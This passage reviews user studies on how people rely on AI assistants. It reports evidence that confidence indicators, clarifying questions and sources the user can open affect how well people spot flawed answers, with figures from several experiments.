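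The researchers showed high and low confidence indicators equally often with right and wrong answers, so the experiment couldn't test whether accurate indicators help people find mistakes. It does show that people give some attention even to uninformative indicators. In interviews with eight users, some took "confidence" to mean the chance that the answer was right, and one took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, which would leave that user little reason to check it again.

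Another approach is for the assistant to ask users what they need before it answers. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that this made people less careful. They had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of every three responses broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling an installation in two weeks when the limit was one week.

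Participants who answered questions accepted 52% of the flawed responses unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct responses (76% compared with 61%), so the questions increased acceptance without making people better at telling good responses from bad ones. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each response, compared with 81 in the other group, and felt that the assistant understood them better. Their general trust in the assistant did not differ from the other group's. They accepted flawed responses more often when the mistake was in a part of the plan that a question had covered (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%).

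The questions also made the responses more personal, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from being asked questions and how much from getting a plan that matched people's preferences. Either way, as an assistant gets to know its users over several turns, they could scrutinize its answers less just as those answers get worse.

Sources the user can open are more promising because they provide evidence from outside the conversation. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which checking the sources made people better at judging when to rely on an AI, although they still relied on it too much. Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that sources help people reject wrong answers but also make them less willing to ask follow-up questions.

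Sources help people notice a mistake only if people open them and the sources can reveal it. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people opened sources for 37% of responses after answering questions and 46% otherwise, a difference that was not significant. Opening the sources could not have exposed the mistakes, because the responses described the sources accurately but conflicted with the user's requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, the researchers also tested factual errors that contradicted a source, and only one person identified the error.

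Many replies from assistants may not include a source that users can open. A phrase such as "according to the official guidelines" gives users nothing to check unless the reply also provides the guidelines. In Biswas and Lin's records, 31.9% of the replies that users could check referred to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.46% contained a link or other source that the user could inspect. The true share with such a source is probably higher, since some sources may have been lost when the chats were exported.
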